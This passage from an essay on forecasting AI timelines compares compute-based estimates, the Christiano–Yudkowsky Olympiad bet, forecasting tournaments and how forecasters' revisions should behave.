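The formula in the Chinchilla study puts the excess error at about 0.13 for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. An ideal judge would catch it after 17 tokens. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a real expert needs 50 times as much text, or about 840 tokens. To pass for human over a 10,000-token paper, the model must cut its excess error twelvefold. Error falls with compute to the power 0.154, so the requirement is

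3 × 10²⁵ × 12^(1/0.154) ≈ 3 × 10³² FLOP

This figure falls between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. It counts as an upper bound under this method because an AI could be transformative without imitating scientists so perfectly.

The Direct Approach forecasts from compute without relying on biology, but its own assumptions affect the result just as much, so it only narrows the range a little. Doubling either the length of the paper the model must write or the judge's skill multiplies the compute requirement by about 90. The model in the example needs an excess error of 0.011, and Chinchilla's estimate of the error floor is 1.69, so getting the floor wrong by less than 1% could invalidate the calculation. The formula also has to hold for seven orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4.

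### What a compute slowdown would do

If horizons grow because compute grows, a forecaster who extends the horizon trend is also assuming that developers will keep buying more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out what happens if they don't. It treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, and algorithmic progress as the product of experiments, which also use compute. In the long run this gives

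growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. γ is the effect of training compute on the horizon, about 0.45, so ten times the compute alone makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. r is the effect of experimental compute on algorithms, about 0.95 at OpenAI. Since both are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling becomes a 14-month one.

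OpenAI's spending forecasts implied slower compute growth from about 2028. Under those forecasts, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If each extra order of magnitude of compute also yields a little less improvement than the last, as the evidence weakly suggests, the delays are longer.

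The formula, which links a steady horizon trend to a steady compute trend, was tested when the horizon trend sped up. For horizons to double every 3.6 months instead of every seven, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to about fifteenfold. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so some other change must have lengthened horizons, most likely reinforcement learning.

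The slowdown forecast could still be right, because a burst of progress from a new training method can run out. But the model also assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without more chips. If METR is right about Anthropic, that assumption is now the one most in doubt.

### Did either trend give warning?

The compute trend gave no warning of faster growth, but the horizon data contained a hint. Kwa and colleagues found early on that the 2024 models alone implied a horizon that doubled every three months, close to the rate METR reports now. They didn't trust a trend based on so few models, so they extended the data back to 2019 and got the well-known seven-month doubling time. They still wrote in the paper that growth might have sped up, and that on the recent trend a one-month horizon could come in 2027 or even late 2026.

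Their caution was reasonable at the time, but it shows how long it takes to confirm that a trend has changed. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year, compared with 210 historically, and still thought progress was perhaps only somewhat faster than before. METR's revision came in January 2026, about two years after the faster growth began. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months for two years, when the true figure is 3.6 months, ends up wrong by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI's comparison of curves has the same delay.

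Reasoning about causes did better than either trend line. Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models to act over many steps would probably speed up the trend and that limits on compute would slow it. They also expected AI to automate a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In November 2026 the horizon was 27 hours, and METR's researchers reported that AI had roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic.

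Few people acted on that reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that, based on public models alone, one can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. The acceleration appears only when the companies' unreleased models are included, and most forecasters can't test those.

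## What happened when forecasters were scored against one another?

When forecasters put probabilities on the same outcome, anyone can later check who came closer, whatever methods they used. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to set up such a test in November 2021, after arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano's first guess was below 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs, because an AI might get lucky in a year when several problems suited machines. He stayed at 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast was "at least 16%". Christiano set out both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) and later treated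 Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. It solved five of the six problems. The deadline caused some confusion, because Yudkowsky had written "by end of 2025" while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, as he explains in a comment on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

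Christiano had worked out the stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favour. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should now favor Yudkowsky two to one. Odds of a hundred to one would take nearly seven independent wins of the same size. Even two-to-one odds overstate the case, as one commenter argued, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

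The two men were also unlikely to learn much from the bet. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, his expected gain was only 0.05 bits. The bet was informative only because the outcome was one that both had thought improbable.

A market on the play-money prediction site Manifold did better than either Yudkowsky or Christiano on the question. It stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. A forecast of 40% beats Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits, a bigger margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano. But the market was new, and another commenter thought its early behaviour was odd.

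Christiano had also said in advance that gold would raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Gold without solving the hardest problem would move him in the same direction, but less. He didn't think the bet tested whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. It didn't test trend extrapolation either, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

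### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much larger test. In 2022 it asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other threats. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. On four of them, AI did much better than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

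| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts gave Olympiad gold almost the same probability as Christiano did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so by his accounting the experts beat the superforecasters by six bits. But the four results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four scores, so the true margin is smaller.

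Over all 38 questions, however, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. The climate results may explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture as superforecasters did, and both groups expected far too much. The experts seem to have been more optimistic about technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

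Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is fairly good evidence for extrapolation, though many of the questions suited the rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

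### Forecasters who mark their own work

AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
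| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but revenue poorly. They were an unusual group, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Cotra came third.

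The writer Benjamin Todd joined a different panel in August 2025, the one whose Millennium Prize forecasts Tetlock and Karger reported. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he recalls forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI passed 32% in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The people in AI Digest's survey had therefore forecast the same benchmark earlier and more accurately.

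Todd gives two reasons for his error. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't realized that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both are extrapolation mistakes that more attention to the trend would have fixed.

He found that company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem was about 2054.

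*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, by forecasting progress that was too fast overall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. Bug-fixing scores were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Time horizons were almost exactly on pace with the model intended for the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

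Later data raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The grade for AI's contribution to AI research moved most. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked it as behind the scenario in February. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead. Because this grade moved so far in nine months, it is weak evidence about 2027.

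None of this shows whether *AI 2027* is right about its title year, which its writers considered the most likely year. Their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note added after publication (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

Plain hit rates are harder to interpret. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell whether 48% is good, because that depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand.

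### Should forecasts keep moving the same way?

Forecasters' revisions are also informative. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expected to be more confident next year, she would already have a reason to be more confident now.

Christiano's plans for the Olympiad bet show how this works. He gave gold an 8% chance and said that it would raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. If x is his probability after four years without gold, then

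0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

so x is about 23.7%. The small chance of a large move up has to balance the large chance of a small move down. Most of the time, his forecast should have drifted slightly towards later dates.

A forecaster's median date can shift in a predictable direction even when she has made no mistake. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that TAI arrives in 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2050, and she will find out which next year. Her median is 2050, and it will either stay there or jump to 2030. Her average date, 2042, will move 12 years earlier or eight years later, and those moves cancel out on average. A run of earlier medians is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a run of rising probabilities for the same event.

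Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a team of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 in November 2026. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast the same month, and Mother Jones describes a general move to shorter timelines among people worried about AI takeover, including some who had been more sceptical. If these people were all reacting to METR's report on Anthropic, their revisions count as only one piece of evidence.

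Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major update on that report must have been mistaken before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same speed-up. This goes a little too far. A large update is the right response to a real surprise, as Christiano's would have been, and it shows a mistake only if the forecaster should have expected roughly those findings. Outsiders did learn something from the report, because METR's researchers had seen private data and had no product to sell. But Mowshowitz is right to the extent that much of what they reported was predictable from the companies' own statements.

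There is better evidence of a predictable error in the forecasts of superforecasters and experts. They underestimated AI progress in 2022, and again on FrontierMath in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel's earlier errors gave reason to expect that these forecasts would also be too low.

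The same panel has been slower to change its long-run views. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, whose earlier forecasts had been further off, raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

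A forecaster whose dates keep moving earlier should make the whole expected revision at once. Suppose she says that TAI is six years away, and her date has been moving a year earlier every year. Each year the wait shrinks by two years, one because time has passed and one because of the revision. If that continues, TAI arrives in three years, and she should say so now. But this makes sense only if she believes that the cause of her past errors is still there. Todd thinks he had corrected his by the end of 2025, in which case extending the old pattern would make his dates too early.

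The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Unpredictable revisions go in both directions like this, but they can also be too large. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all their changes, up to the day the answer is known, add up on average to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a start of 50%. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, back to 50% and then to 80% has already reached 0.27 with the question still open. This can happen by chance on one question, but a forecaster who does it on many is overreacting to news.

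### Disagreements that the scores didn't reach

The tests settled some narrow questions. They showed that an AI could win Olympiad gold by 2025, and that superforecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts had. They gave much less evidence about whose long-run view is right. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

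One reason is that both camps can expect the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much one can infer from a benchmark about the distance to AGI, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't favour either of them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also struggled to find a bet about smooth progress itself. Yudkowsky had named several things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win only when the end looked close, and by then the winnings would be of little use to him. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found none that would resolve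 in time.

By late 2026 it was harder to say what the two had disagreed about. One commenter on the Olympiad bet admitted losing track, and thought people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Christiano now thinks very rapid progress may be close, and Mother Jones quotes him saying there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. His shorter timelines don't show that he has given up on smooth progress.

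More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. On a logarithmic score, the experts would lead by about three bits if he does, and the superforecasters by about an eighth of a bit if he does not.
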